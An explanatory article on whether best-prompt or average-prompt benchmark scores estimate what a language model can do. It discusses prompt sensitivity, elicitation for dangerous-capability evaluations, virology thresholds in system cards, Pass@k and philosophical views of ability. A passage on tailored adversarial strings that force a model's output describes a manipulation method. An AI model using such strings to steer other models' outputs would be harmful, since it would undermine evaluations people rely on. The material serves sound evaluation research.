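# Best-prompt and average-prompt scores as estimates of what a language model can do

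## What best-prompt and average-prompt scores are

A language model's best-prompt score is its highest score on a test across several wordings of the instructions. Its average-prompt score is the mean across the same wordings. Evaluators use these scores because a model may answer a question correctly under one wording and incorrectly under another that means the same thing. The two scores can differ widely, so the evaluator has to decide which one to treat as the measure of what the model can do.

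### From a question to a table of results

Most tests of language models are benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. A question may be a multiple-choice item, a logic puzzle or a small task such as picking the word that rhymes with another. The evaluator usually inserts each question into a prompt template, a fixed instruction with a gap for the question. One template in *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024), a study of how wording affects benchmark scores, is 'Write a word that omits the letter "{letter}"'. The testing software replaces {letter} with one letter after another and sends each finished prompt to the model.

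A paraphrase is a reworded template that asks for the same task. Replacing "omits" with "lacks" in the template above wouldn't change what a human reader does, but it lowered the accuracy of one model, UltraLM-13B, from 0.62 to 0.19 and raised that of another, Flan-T5-XL, from 0.54 to 0.81. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and Mizrahi and colleagues picked them to illustrate large effects, so these changes don't indicate the typical effect. They do show that a wording can help one model and hurt another, so an evaluator can't choose one good template and use it for every model. Most benchmarks don't address this problem. MMLU and BIG-bench, two of the best known, supply a single template per task, so a score on either is strictly a score for one wording.

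A scorer turns each reply into a mark. The simplest, exact string matching, gives credit only if the reply is identical to the stored answer. Mizrahi and colleagues used it for their BIG-bench tasks and conceded that it is somewhat strict. If the stored answer is "B" and the model writes "The answer is B", the model gets no credit. A template can therefore raise a score by getting the model to reply in the expected form, without making it better at the task. Open-ended questions need a more flexible scorer, often a second language model that marks replies against written criteria. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to check a sample of such marks against human ones.

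The following example is invented. An evaluator wants to know whether a model has some dangerous skill and puts the same 200 questions to it under 20 different prompts. The scorer gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The results fill a table with one row per prompt and one column per question, 4,000 marks in all. A corner of it might look like this:

| (invented data) | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | … | Question 200 | Score |
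|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | … | 1 | 0.42 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … | 0 | 0.37 |
| Prompt 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | … | 1 | 0.52 |
| … | … | … | … | … | … | … |

The last column shows the share of the 200 questions that the model gets right under each prompt. In the part of the table shown here, the model gets Question 1 right and Question 2 wrong under every prompt, while its success on Questions 3 and 200 depends on the prompt. The model may get different questions right under two prompts that have the same score.

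### The four summary scores

Write $x_{pq}$ for the mark in the row of prompt $p$ and the column of question $q$. With $Q$ questions, the score of prompt $p$ is

$$s_p = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} x_{pq}$$

With $P$ prompts, the average-prompt score is the mean of the $P$ row scores, and the best-prompt score is the largest of them:

$$\text{Average} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=1}^{P} s_p \qquad\qquad \text{Best} = \max_{p}\, s_p$$

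In the example, $Q$ is 200 and $P$ is 20. The average score is 0.42, or 84 right answers, and the best is 0.52, or 104 right answers. The standard deviation across prompts, which is roughly the usual distance between a prompt's score and the average, is 0.05, or ten questions. The best prompt therefore scored two standard deviations above the average.

Both scores depend on which prompts the evaluator included, but in different ways. Adding a dozen clumsy templates lowers the average and leaves the best score unchanged. Adding prompts of any quality can raise the best score but never lower it, so a best-prompt score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports how many prompts were tried.

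Mizrahi and colleagues call the two figures maximum performance and average performance, and build two more out of them. The first is saturation, which measures how close the average comes to the best:

$$\text{Saturation} = 1 - (\text{Best} - \text{Average})$$

In the example this is 1 − (0.52 − 0.42) = 0.90. A saturation of 1 means that every prompt gave the same score. It doesn't mean that the score was good: a model that gets 0.10 under all 20 prompts has perfect saturation. To bring the level back in, they multiply:

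$$\text{Combined} = \text{Saturation} \times \text{Best}$$

which gives 0.90 × 0.52 = 0.468. The model for this was the F1 score, a standard figure in machine learning that merges two measures of accuracy into one, and the purpose was to find models that are both strong at their peak and steady across wordings. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of tasks in Italian, takes over all four scores.

Two models can have the same combined score even when their best-prompt scores are far apart, which matters when assessing danger. Suppose a second model also averages 0.42 but reaches 0.90 under its best prompt. Its saturation is 1 − 0.48 = 0.52, and its combined score is 0.52 × 0.90, which is again 0.468, although the first model answers barely half the questions correctly under its best prompt. With the average held at 0.42, the combined score rises until the best-prompt score reaches 0.71 and then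 falls, because the penalty for varying between prompts grows faster than the reward for a higher best score. A company choosing a model for a chatbot may well want that penalty. Someone worried about what a determined user could get out of the model would not, since such a user needs only one prompt that works.

### Elicitation and thresholds

Trying 20 prompts is a modest form of elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the purpose of elicitation as unlocking or enhancing a model's latent abilities after training. Besides rewording the instructions, an evaluator can give the model a Python interpreter or internet access, generate several answers and keep the best, or place the model inside a scaffold, a program that calls it repeatedly and guides it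 through a long task. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The best of 20 paraphrases therefore covers a small part of what a skilled user could try.

A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the prompt failed to bring it out, and the score alone doesn't distinguish these explanations. The International Network warns that a prompt ill-suited to a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is a claim about a testing configuration unless it comes with an account of the elicitation. The International Network also notes that elicitation need not always aim at the upper limit. If the evaluator wants to know how a model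 performs in ordinary use, the right amount of elicitation is whatever ordinary use involves.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause serious harm, for instance by assisting with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* calls a capability dangerous only if it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. It describes a gate as a threshold beyond which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor. Such an evaluation informs decisions about release and safeguards, so it needs a score at which the decision changes. Scores of 0.48 and 0.52 differ only slightly on an ordinary benchmark, but they may lead to different actions if the threshold is 0.50.

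Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) puts this arrangement into practice. It defines "critical capability levels" in words, as levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to these levels, and sets alert thresholds meant to be reached first. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually involves tighter security or limits on deployment, but it can also involve moving the alert threshold if the model turns out to be far from the critical level. Because other people may put much more effort into eliciting a capability than Google put into assessing it, the framework concludes that evaluations need a margin of caution.

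Outside reviewers have pressed companies on the same point. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for justifying that its elicitation matched that of real attackers. The company had listed prompt engineering, further training and tool use among its methods, but had not based them on any estimate of what attackers would do.

Some reported scores fall close to a cut-off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 treats a score above 0.80 on two long virology tasks as notable. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 on one and 0.87 on the other. The first score is only 0.01 above the cut-off, and many changes to the prompt's wording could plausibly shift it by more than that. On a separate virology test with images, the cut-off was 0.221, the average score of human experts. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, so no ordinary change of prompt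 would have brought it below the cut-off.

Scores on that second test also shifted when the test software changed. After Anthropic updated the software to support newer models' reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic did not consider the differences meaningful, and they did not affect the verdict because both models were far above the bar. A change of the same size to the 0.81 score could have affected the verdict.

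No single score settles these decisions. The threshold relevant to the virology tests is defined in words, as whether the model can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic judged this from scores, expert red teaming (attempts by specialists to get dangerous help out of the model) and other evidence. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on the system card for the next pair of models, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the newer model had not crossed the company's second, higher biology threshold, but complained that nobody outside could tell what score would have counted as crossing it. An explicit cut-off would answer that complaint, but it would also make the choice of prompts, and anything else that affects the score, matter more.

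### Two verdicts on one model

In the invented example, the danger threshold is 0.50, or 100 right answers out of 200. An evaluator who reports the average-prompt score of 0.42 concludes that the model is below the threshold by 16 questions. A colleague with the same table reports the observed best, which is the highest score on the same questions used to pick the prompt. That score is 0.52, so the colleague concludes that the model is above the threshold by four questions. Both evaluators used all the data and calculated correctly. The combined score of 0.468 can't serve as a compromise, because the threshold is a share of questions answered correctly and the combined score isn't such a share under any prompt.

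The threshold is meant to guard against what the model could do across the wider universe of similar questions, not just the 200 it was tested on. *New Report* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across that wider universe, and notes that the two may differ meaningfully. For a single prompt, the second quantity is its true score, the score the model would get with that prompt on an unlimited supply of similar questions. The table contains only an estimate of it, made from 200 questions. The colleague who reports 0.52 can argue that the model did answer 104 questions correctly, and that no wording can get a model to do what it is incapable of doing. Lucky guesses aside, that is nearly right about those 200 questions, but it doesn't establish the model's accuracy on the wider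 universe.

The winning prompt beat the average by 0.10, which could reflect the model's ability, luck, or both. The prompt's wording may have made the task clearer, in which case the model would keep scoring about 0.52 on new questions and anyone who found the prompt could use it. Alternatively, several of the 20 prompts may be about equally good, and this one may have scored highest because the 200 questions happened to suit it. Its score on new questions would then fall back towards 0.42. Statisticians call this kind of overstatement selection bias. Because the score clears the threshold by only 0.02, even a small share of luck would be enough to change the verdict.

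## Deciding what the score should estimate

The evaluator who reported 0.42 and the colleague who reported 0.52 were both trying to say what the model can do. That phrase can refer to at least four quantities, and neither score is right or wrong until they agree on one. All four concern the wider set of similar questions, not only the 200 in the test.

| Quantity | Who needs it | What estimates it |
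|---|---|---|
| Expected score under the prompts ordinary users write | A company that wants to know how well a chatbot will serve the public | The average over a sample of real users' prompts |
| True best within a fixed set | A developer who will build one of a few templates into a product | The best-prompt score, which tends to come out too high |
| Procedure score | A team that will repeat its prompt search for every new model, or an analyst who has an attacker with limited time in mind | The score on held-out questions of whatever prompt the search returns |
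| Latent capability | An evaluator who has to rule out a danger | No summary of the table of marks; a good score on fresh questions only sets a floor |

A score meant to estimate performance in ordinary use should be a weighted average. If $t_p$ is the true score of prompt $p$, and $w_p$ is the share of users who write something like it, the expected score is $\sum_p w_p t_p$. The average-prompt score weights every prompt equally, so it can differ from the expected score even without sampling noise. Suppose that 90% of users write something close to one of five prompts in the invented example, and that those five average 0.46. The other fifteen must then average about 0.41 for the average-prompt score to be 0.42, while the expected score for users is about 0.455.

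The true best is simply the largest $t_p$ in the set. The procedure score takes more explaining. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, define it for any "tuner", a procedure that tries out prompts on a sample of development questions $D$ and returns one of them. For a search budget $B$ it is

$$\theta(B) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mu(W^{\text{new}}, \hat{a}(B; D))\big]$$

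where $\hat{a}(B; D)$ is the prompt that the tuner returns, $W^{\text{new}}$ is a fresh question, and $\mu$ is the model's expected mark on that question with that prompt. The expectation averages over the development questions, the tuner's own random choices and the fresh question, so the result describes a way of searching and not a particular prompt. Zhang and colleagues contrast two questions that an evaluator might be asking. One is retrospective: which candidate looked best on the questions at hand? The other is operational: if we ran the same search again and used its result on new questions, how well would we do on average? Without a search, the two have the same answer.

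Suppose the true best among the 20 invented prompts is 0.48. A search that scores each prompt on 200 questions will sometimes pick a different prompt, with a true score of perhaps 0.44 or 0.45, so its procedure score might be 0.46. That score can't exceed 0.48 if the search is limited to those 20 prompts. The observed best of 0.52 is higher than both the true best and the procedure score.

Latent capability also covers prompts nobody has written yet and adaptations such as fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). It is at least as high as the other three. If the winning prompt scored 0.52 again on a large set of new questions, that would be good evidence that latent capability is at least about 0.52. A low score under 20 prompts doesn't put an upper limit on latent capability.

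### How purpose decides between the average and the maximum

Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the purpose of an evaluation should determine the summary, and that no single metric will serve everyone. A developer building one application, such as a tool that sorts news articles by sentiment, inserts every user's text into the same template. The maximum is the relevant figure for that developer, since the product will never use the other templates. The researchers add that the developer should confirm the chosen template on a new sample of questions. A company presenting a new model doesn't know which prompts its customers will write. Mizrahi and colleagues want such companies to report the average as standard practice, since a few unusual prompts have less influence on it.

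The two recommendations can produce very different scores for the same model. On a task about rhyming words, Falcon-Instruct-7b and Vicuna-13b tied for first place by maximum performance, at 0.74, but their averages were 0.17 and 0.15. A developer with the right template could use either model, but a customer who read "0.74" in an announcement and then wrote an ordinary prompt would probably be disappointed.

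Each summary also depends on how the evaluator assembled the prompts, so knowing the purpose isn't enough. The average depends on who wrote them. Most of the paraphrases in this study came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which reworded the benchmarks' own instructions. When Mizrahi and colleagues tested four OpenAI models, the original instructions beat the estimated average of the paraphrases in 72.5% of cases. For one model, davinci, the original instructions scored 21 percentage points higher on average. An evaluator who averaged over only the original instructions would usually have reported a higher score for the same model. Neither set is a sample of what users write, so either average would match performance in ordinary use only by luck.

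The maximum score depends heavily on how many prompts are tried. If the scores of possible prompts followed a bell curve with the invented example's mean of 0.42 and standard deviation of 0.05, the highest of five randomly drawn prompts would average about 0.48, the highest of 20 about 0.51, and the highest of 100 about 0.55. The model would therefore usually fall below the danger threshold of 0.50 if an evaluator tried five prompts, but almost always above it if they tried 100. This holds whether the spread comes from real differences between prompts or from luck.

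As an evaluator adds prompts from the same source, the average score stabilizes, but the maximum keeps rising. The model's "best score" therefore has no fixed value until the evaluator specifies either the list of prompts or how much effort goes into finding a good prompt. When evaluating what an attacker could do, the effort is usually easier to specify.

### Typical and maximum performance in people

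Psychologists have faced a version of this problem for decades. In 1960 Lee Cronbach distinguished tests of typical performance from tests of maximum performance. Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli applied the distinction to work in 1988 (Klehe and Anderson, *Working Hard and Working Smart*, 2007). Typical performance is what people will do from day to day, when they are barely aware of being assessed, nobody has told them to do their best, and the observer averages over a long period. Maximum performance is what they can do when they know someone is evaluating them, accept an instruction to do their best, and take a test short enough for them to keep up the effort.

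This theory attributes the gap mainly to motivation. Klehe and Anderson tested it by having 138 participants spend 90 minutes looking up product prices on two hardware retailers' websites. Under maximum-performance conditions, motivation rose and correlated less with performance, while knowledge and skill correlated more. This gives some support for using maximum performance to measure ability, because when everyone tries hard, differences in performance depend more on what people know how to do.

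Psychologists measure maximum performance by setting up conditions that should bring out full effort and accepting whatever score follows. Taking a language model's best score from 20 prompts is only loosely parallel. It is more like letting someone sit an exam 20 times and keeping the top mark. An evaluator could follow the psychologists' method by choosing a clear prompt, generous time for reasoning and suitable tools in advance, then reporting the one result. This would avoid selection bias.

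A prompt can also do more than the equivalent of motivating a worker. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, distinguish between prompting techniques by what they do. Placing a few solved examples before the question helps get the model to attempt the intended task instead of some other one, which resembles raising a worker's motivation. Asking the model to reason step by step has a different effect, which is to make an attempt more likely to succeed.

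### What it takes to have a capability

Harding and Sharadin draw on philosophical work on human abilities to define model capabilities. They suggest that people in machine learning already use what they call the orthodox analysis, in which a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds across the relevant questions under some background conditions, including the prompt. In the invented table, this means the model has the capability if its true best, the highest true score for any prompt, reaches a pass mark.

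One merit of the orthodox analysis is that it requires reliability. Harding and Sharadin show why this matters by imagining a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each word fragment at random. UNIFORM could by chance produce any text that a real model produces, but hardly anyone would credit it with the real model's abilities. Another merit is that the analysis separates competence from performance. A model doesn't lose a capability because one prompt fails to bring it out, just as an expert who can spot forged Ming vases keeps that ability in a badly lit room.

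The weakness is that success can be a coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model hasn't done the addition. Harding and Sharadin therefore also require that, under some background conditions, the model reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output was directed at the task. They call producing such output "trying", without assuming that models have intentions. Their test for trying is behavioural. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the evaluator changes only the phrasing. If the user asked for 24 + 34 under the same instruction, the model would still output 57, which shows that it wasn't adding.

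In practice the evaluator would discard every output that wasn't an attempt and score the rest. This can raise a score considerably. Suppose that under the winning prompt in the invented example the model refused 20 of the 200 questions, and the scorer marked each refusal as wrong. Discarding the refusals raises the score from 0.52 (104 out of 200) to 0.58 (104 out of 180). Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often test models that developers have trained to refuse, so how they treat refusals matters a good deal. However, Harding and Sharadin warn against drawing conclusions when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

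Their definition has trouble with a model whose training stops it from attempting the harmful task under any prompt. If the model would still succeed if it tried, the definition credits it with the capability, although most people would say that the training had removed it. As a possible repair, they suggest asking whether some action practically available to the model would lead to the result. In an evaluation of danger, which actions count as available depends on what an attacker can do to the model.

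An evaluator can talk about latent capability without believing that each capability has its own mechanism inside the model. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) argues that this stricter view is too demanding, since its defenders would have to show that such mechanisms exist. The paper instead treats a capability as a concept justified by its regular connections with other things researchers can observe, which make it useful for describing and predicting what models do. By that standard, a claim of latent capability based on a single prompt is weak until it predicts something else, such as the score on new questions.

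### Whether one success proves ability

The colleague who reported 0.52 could still insist that a model can do whatever it has done. Philosophers disagree about this principle. Mandelkern (2024) defends it in *Chance, Ability, and Control* with the case of Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in a thousand throws. If someone asks how likely Susie is to be able to hit the bullseye at 3 pm, the natural answer is 0.1%, which is also the chance that she will hit it. That makes sense if hitting the bullseye on a particular throw means she was able to hit it on that throw.

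Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and Success*, rejects the principle. A poor darts player might never miss the board but often hit the top half when aiming for the bottom, and vice versa. The next dart will land in one half or the other, but before the throw the player can't truthfully say "I can hit the top" or "I can hit the bottom". If the board is divided into a million numbered regions, the principle implies that there is one particular region the player is able to hit, which is hard to believe.

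This dispute is about single acts at particular times. Mandelkern grants that doing something once doesn't show that a person can do it in general, and a claim about the wider universe of questions is a claim about general ability. So even Mandelkern's defense of the principle doesn't support the colleague's claim. The dartboard is still a useful comparison. The evidence is how high the top prompt scored and whether it would score that high again. Coming top isn't evidence by itself, because one of the 20 prompts had to, just as the dart had to land somewhere.

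Guessing is the most familiar way to succeed without ability. Researchers often report Pass@k, the chance that a model gets a question right at least once in $k$ independent tries, averaged over all the questions. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses it to find the limits of a model's reasoning, and counts a problem as within the model's potential scope if any of the $k$ answers is correct. If each try has a chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1 - (1-p)^k$. A model that guesses blindly among four options has $p = 0.25$, so it has a 99.7% chance of getting a question right at least once in 20 tries. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a set of probability problems that had only 30 different answers. A small model "solved" every problem in the set when given 8,192 tries.

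A best-prompt score is much less exposed to guessing, because the same prompt has to work for every question. If a blind guesser answered 200 four-option questions under each of 20 prompts, its best score would be about 0.31 on average, so blind guessing can't plausibly explain a score of 0.52. Guessing becomes a problem if the evaluator picks the best prompt separately for each question, which turns the best-prompt score into something like Pass@20. The number of options also matters. On true-or-false questions, a blind guesser would average 0.50 and reach the danger threshold.

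One remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. The 2025 reasoning study included a manual check of this kind for a subset of outputs. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) built the check into a metric, CoT-Pass@k, which counts a success only if the written chain of reasoning is also correct. On current models, the extra check adds almost nothing. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026), an audit that used the original judging procedure, found that the average difference between Pass@k and CoT-Pass@k fell from 19.7 points to 4.1 across two generations of models.

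Dragoi and colleagues prefer to ask for reliability. Their metric, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which the model's chance of success is at least $\tau$. Writing $G(\tau)$ for that share, they prove that

$$\text{Pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\, G(\tau)\, d\tau$$

As $k$ grows, the weight $k(1-\tau)^{k-1}$ concentrates near $\tau = 0$, so Pass@k increasingly rewards problems that the model almost never solves. On five kinds of maths problem that went beyond the models' training examples, a model had at least a 20% chance of success on 14.9% of the problems before extra training, but at least an 80% chance on only 1.1%. After one form of extra training, these figures rose to 33.6% and 23.3%.

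How much reliability to demand depends on the user. A hacker who can test code by running it may be content with one success in fifty tries. Someone following a laboratory procedure can't easily test fifty versions, and may not recognise the right one. Harding and Sharadin note that for some harms, such as hate speech, even a single instance may be concerning.

Prompts that give away the answer pose a different problem, because they can produce success every time. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) took passages from Wikipedia and searched for short strings that would make a model continue each passage with a chosen word fragment. Adding at most ten fragments produced the true continuation at least 97% of the time, and adding four or fewer could make some of the least likely continuations the most likely. The researchers knew which output they wanted and tailored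 each string to it, so the information about the right answer came from them. The models were small ones from 2023, but this reasoning applies to models of any size.

A fixed template can't be tailored to each question in this way, but it can still leak information about the answers, for example through worked examples that closely resemble the test questions or a note that the answer is usually C. Evaluators can detect this as they would the "output 57" prompt, by changing the questions and checking whether the model still succeeds. If the evaluator fixed the template before anyone involved had seen the new questions, the template can't contain their answers. Harding and Sharadin think evaluators should compare models using the prompts that suit each model best, and they rely on their "trying" condition to exclude prompts from which the model merely repeats the answer.

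Prompts that only an expert could write are harder to classify. A virologist's prompt might list the steps at which a procedure usually fails and ask the model to deal with each in turn. HELM, a well-known set of benchmarks, treats prompts as part of user behaviour and gives every model the same ones. Harding and Sharadin reply that this confuses what a model can do with what a particular user can do with it. If the virologist's prompt works reliably on new questions without containing the answers, it counts towards the model's true best and its latent capability. It has little bearing on the expected score for ordinary users, who wouldn't have written it.

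For an evaluator worried about novices, it matters whether the expertise is needed once or for every question. If one expert writes a template that works across the whole range of questions, anyone can copy it, so the novice's lack of knowledge offers little protection. But if an expert has to rewrite the prompt for each question and judge each reply, the score reflects the expert's skill as well as the model's, and a novice with the same model might do far worse.

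## Choosing the prompts and measuring the spread

The standard deviation of 0.05 in the invented example depends on which 20 prompts the evaluator chose, as do the average and the maximum. Twenty light edits of one sentence might produce a standard deviation of 0.01, while prompts from twenty different writers might produce 0.10. An evaluator who measures the spread of scores across prompts therefore has to say where the prompts came from. The choice of scorer also affects the spread.

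### Building a prompt set

The evaluator first decides which parts of the prompt may vary. For multiple-choice tests, *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) varied four parts: the wording of the instruction, the order of the answer options, the labels on the options (letters, numbers or Roman numerals) and the separators between them. Ten choices for each part would give 10,000 prompts, so evaluators usually draw a random sample.

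Most evaluators ask a language model to write the paraphrases. Mizrahi and colleagues produced about 5,000 paraphrases for 25 tasks by using GPT-3.5-Turbo in three ways. First, they asked it to reword the benchmark's own instruction. Second, they asked it to describe the task and then write new instructions from the description. Third, they split the second method into three separate calls, one of which used sample questions and answers.

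Some of these paraphrases no longer described the same task. A member of the team read all of them and kept 90% for LMENTRY, a set of simple word tasks, and 84% for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. That left about 240 paraphrases per LMENTRY task and 175 per BIG-bench Hard task. A second reader checked 375 of the paraphrases. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77 for the word tasks but only 0.49 for the reasoning tasks, so even careful readers can disagree about whether two instructions are equivalent.

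Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that other evaluators can skip this check, because removing the faulty paraphrases hardly changed how the models ranked. That is reasonable for comparing models, but less safe for estimating one model's best-prompt score. A single faulty paraphrase that happens to make the task easier barely changes the average, but it may well produce the highest score. Reading the highest-scoring prompt takes a minute and would catch most such cases.

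In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the words of each prompt fixed and varied only the format. They wrote a small grammar for prompt formats. A field such as "Passage: {text}" has a descriptor ("Passage"), a separator (the colon and space) and a slot for the text. The grammar can put the descriptor in capitals, swap the colon for a dash, change the spacing between fields or relabel options from (A) to [I]. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, so nobody needs to check that they mean the same thing. This method covers only a narrow kind of variety, since real users' prompts differ in much more than formatting.

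Handwritten prompts can cover a wider range of styles. For *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote 12 prompts for each task, three in each of four styles: a bare request, a request that assigns the model a role, one that adds emotional encouragement, and one that specifies the output format.

An evaluator can also reword the questions themselves. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, used the model Qwen3 14B to write up to ten versions each of 222 questions, or 2,131 prompts in all. The model repeatedly failed to reword two questions, so for those the researchers used a mechanical rule that swaps capitalised words joined by "and".

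Rewording a question risks changing what it tests. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) had a model replace words in benchmark questions with synonyms and told it to keep technical terms. One question asks about Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The model changed the correct option from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities". The two phrases mean roughly the same, but only the first is the name of Maslow's theory, so a psychology student might hesitate over the second.

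### The large spreads of 2023 and 2024

Sclar and colleagues define the spread as the highest score minus the lowest. They tested models from the LLaMA-2 and Falcon families, along with GPT-3.5, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. With ten randomly chosen prompt formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B was 76. On one task, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 0.043 to 0.826. Larger models, further training on following instructions, and extra worked examples in the prompt didn't eliminate the spread.

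No format was good for every model. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least two points under one format, there was a 14% chance that another format would reverse the result by at least two points. In about three-quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 questions, so chance variation in the questions doesn't explain them.

The effect of small edits was also hard to predict. Sclar and colleagues took a format, made one small edit and then another, and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about a third of cases, as would be expected if the three scores were in random order. An evaluator therefore can't expect to reach a good format by improving a poor one step by step.

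A range grows as the evaluator adds prompts, which is a drawback in a measure of spread. Increasing the number of formats from 10 to 20 would add at least five points of spread for about 17% of tasks. Standard deviations from 10 prompts and from 100 are at least roughly comparable, but ranges aren't.

The researchers used Thompson sampling to find the highest- and lowest-scoring formats without running every format on every question. The program keeps a count of right and wrong answers for each format. In each round, it draws a random accuracy for each format from the range that is plausible given the counts so far. It then tests the format with the highest draw on a few more questions and updates its counts. Promising formats get most of the questions, but untested ones are still sometimes tested because their plausible accuracies cover a wide range. The program uses half its tests to find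 the highest score and half to find the lowest. With 320 formats and 51,200 answers per task, the estimated spread came within one point of the true spread, compared with four points when every format got an equal share of the questions. For GPT-3.5, the median spread across 320 formats was 6.4 points and the largest was 56.

Mizrahi and colleagues studied instruction wording on a larger scale: 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million marked answers, with up to 100 questions per template. Their main question was whether different templates rank the models in the same order. They measured this with Kendall's $W$, which treats each template as a judge. Add up the ranks that each model receives from all the templates, and let $V$ be the variance of these sums across the models. With $m$ templates and $n$ models,

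$$W = \frac{V}{m^2(n^2-1)/12}$$

The denominator is the variance the sums would have if every template gave the same ranking. In that case, the best model ranks first on every template and the worst ranks last, so the sums are far apart and $W$ is 1. If the rankings are unrelated, the models have similar sums and $W$ is close to 0.

On the ten LMENTRY tasks, $W$ ranged from 0.27 to 0.54, so the choice of template strongly affected which model came out ahead. On BIG-bench Hard it ranged from 0.63 to 0.87, so the rankings were fairly stable. This may be partly because the researchers had added an example of the expected answer format to every BIG-bench Hard prompt, which they had not done for LMENTRY. On 14 further tasks, $W$ ranged from 0.32 to 0.91. For these tasks they used 7 to 12 templates that people had written after the models' training, so the models couldn't have memorised them.

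Some of the study's best-known results describe extremes. On 15 of 25 tasks, at least one pair of templates produced mostly opposite rankings of the models. But 200 templates form nearly 20,000 pairs, and the most discordant pair is weak evidence of how much the rankings from two randomly chosen templates would differ.

The same caution applies to the one-word and punctuation edits, because the researchers chose these examples for their large differences. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in one template raised the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL from 0.19 to 0.81. Replacing a full stop with a colon raised Nous-Hermes from 0.04 to 0.65. Changing the comma before the two options to a colon raised OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 0.08 to 0.85 on a rhyming task. When the researchers averaged over all the template pairs that differed by one common edit, accuracy changed by 0.05 or less for most models. A few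 edits still had large average effects. For example, changing "excludes" to "lacks" raised the accuracy of Flan-T5-XL by 0.46 and lowered that of the smaller Flan-T5-large by 0.28.

Some of these scores also appear to rest on very few questions. In the task of writing a word without a given letter, the published scores include 0.04, 0.12, 0.19, 0.42, 0.54 and 0.81. All the scores for that task are multiples of 1/26 after rounding, so it probably had 26 questions, one for each letter of the alphabet. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, by Polo, Xu and colleagues, reused the data and is consistent with this inference, as it reports 26 to 100 questions per LMENTRY task. If so, the rise from 0.19 to 0.81 was from 5 right answers to 21, which is hard to attribute to luck. But a single answer changes the score by nearly 0.04, so many of the smaller differences could be sampling noise.

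For four OpenAI models, the researchers couldn't afford to run every template on every question. To estimate the average, they gave each question a randomly chosen template, scored the whole set, and repeated this 20 times. This procedure has no selection bias because it doesn't choose templates by their scores. To estimate the maximum, they searched in stages. They tried all of the roughly 175 templates on 10 questions, tried the best 100 on another 10, ran the best 10 on the remaining questions, and took the one that scored highest.

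The second estimate is probably too high, because the final winner was chosen and scored on the same questions. If the letter task did have 26 questions, the first two rounds used 20, leaving six for comparing the last ten templates. Mizrahi and colleagues report that text-davinci-002 passed 90% on eight of ten tasks with the chosen paraphrases, and that 26 of 40 comparisons with the original instructions were statistically significant. They used McNemar's test, which assumes that nobody chose the template based on its results. Some of the gains are surely real, given their size, but the study doesn't show how large they would be on new questions.

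### Spread that comes from the scorer

Suppose that in the invented example the model answers 104 of the 200 questions correctly under each of two prompts, so both prompts should score 0.52. If one prompt leads the model to write 20 of those answers in a form the scorer rejects, that prompt scores 0.42. The evaluator would then mistake a ten-point difference caused by answer format for an effect of wording on ability.

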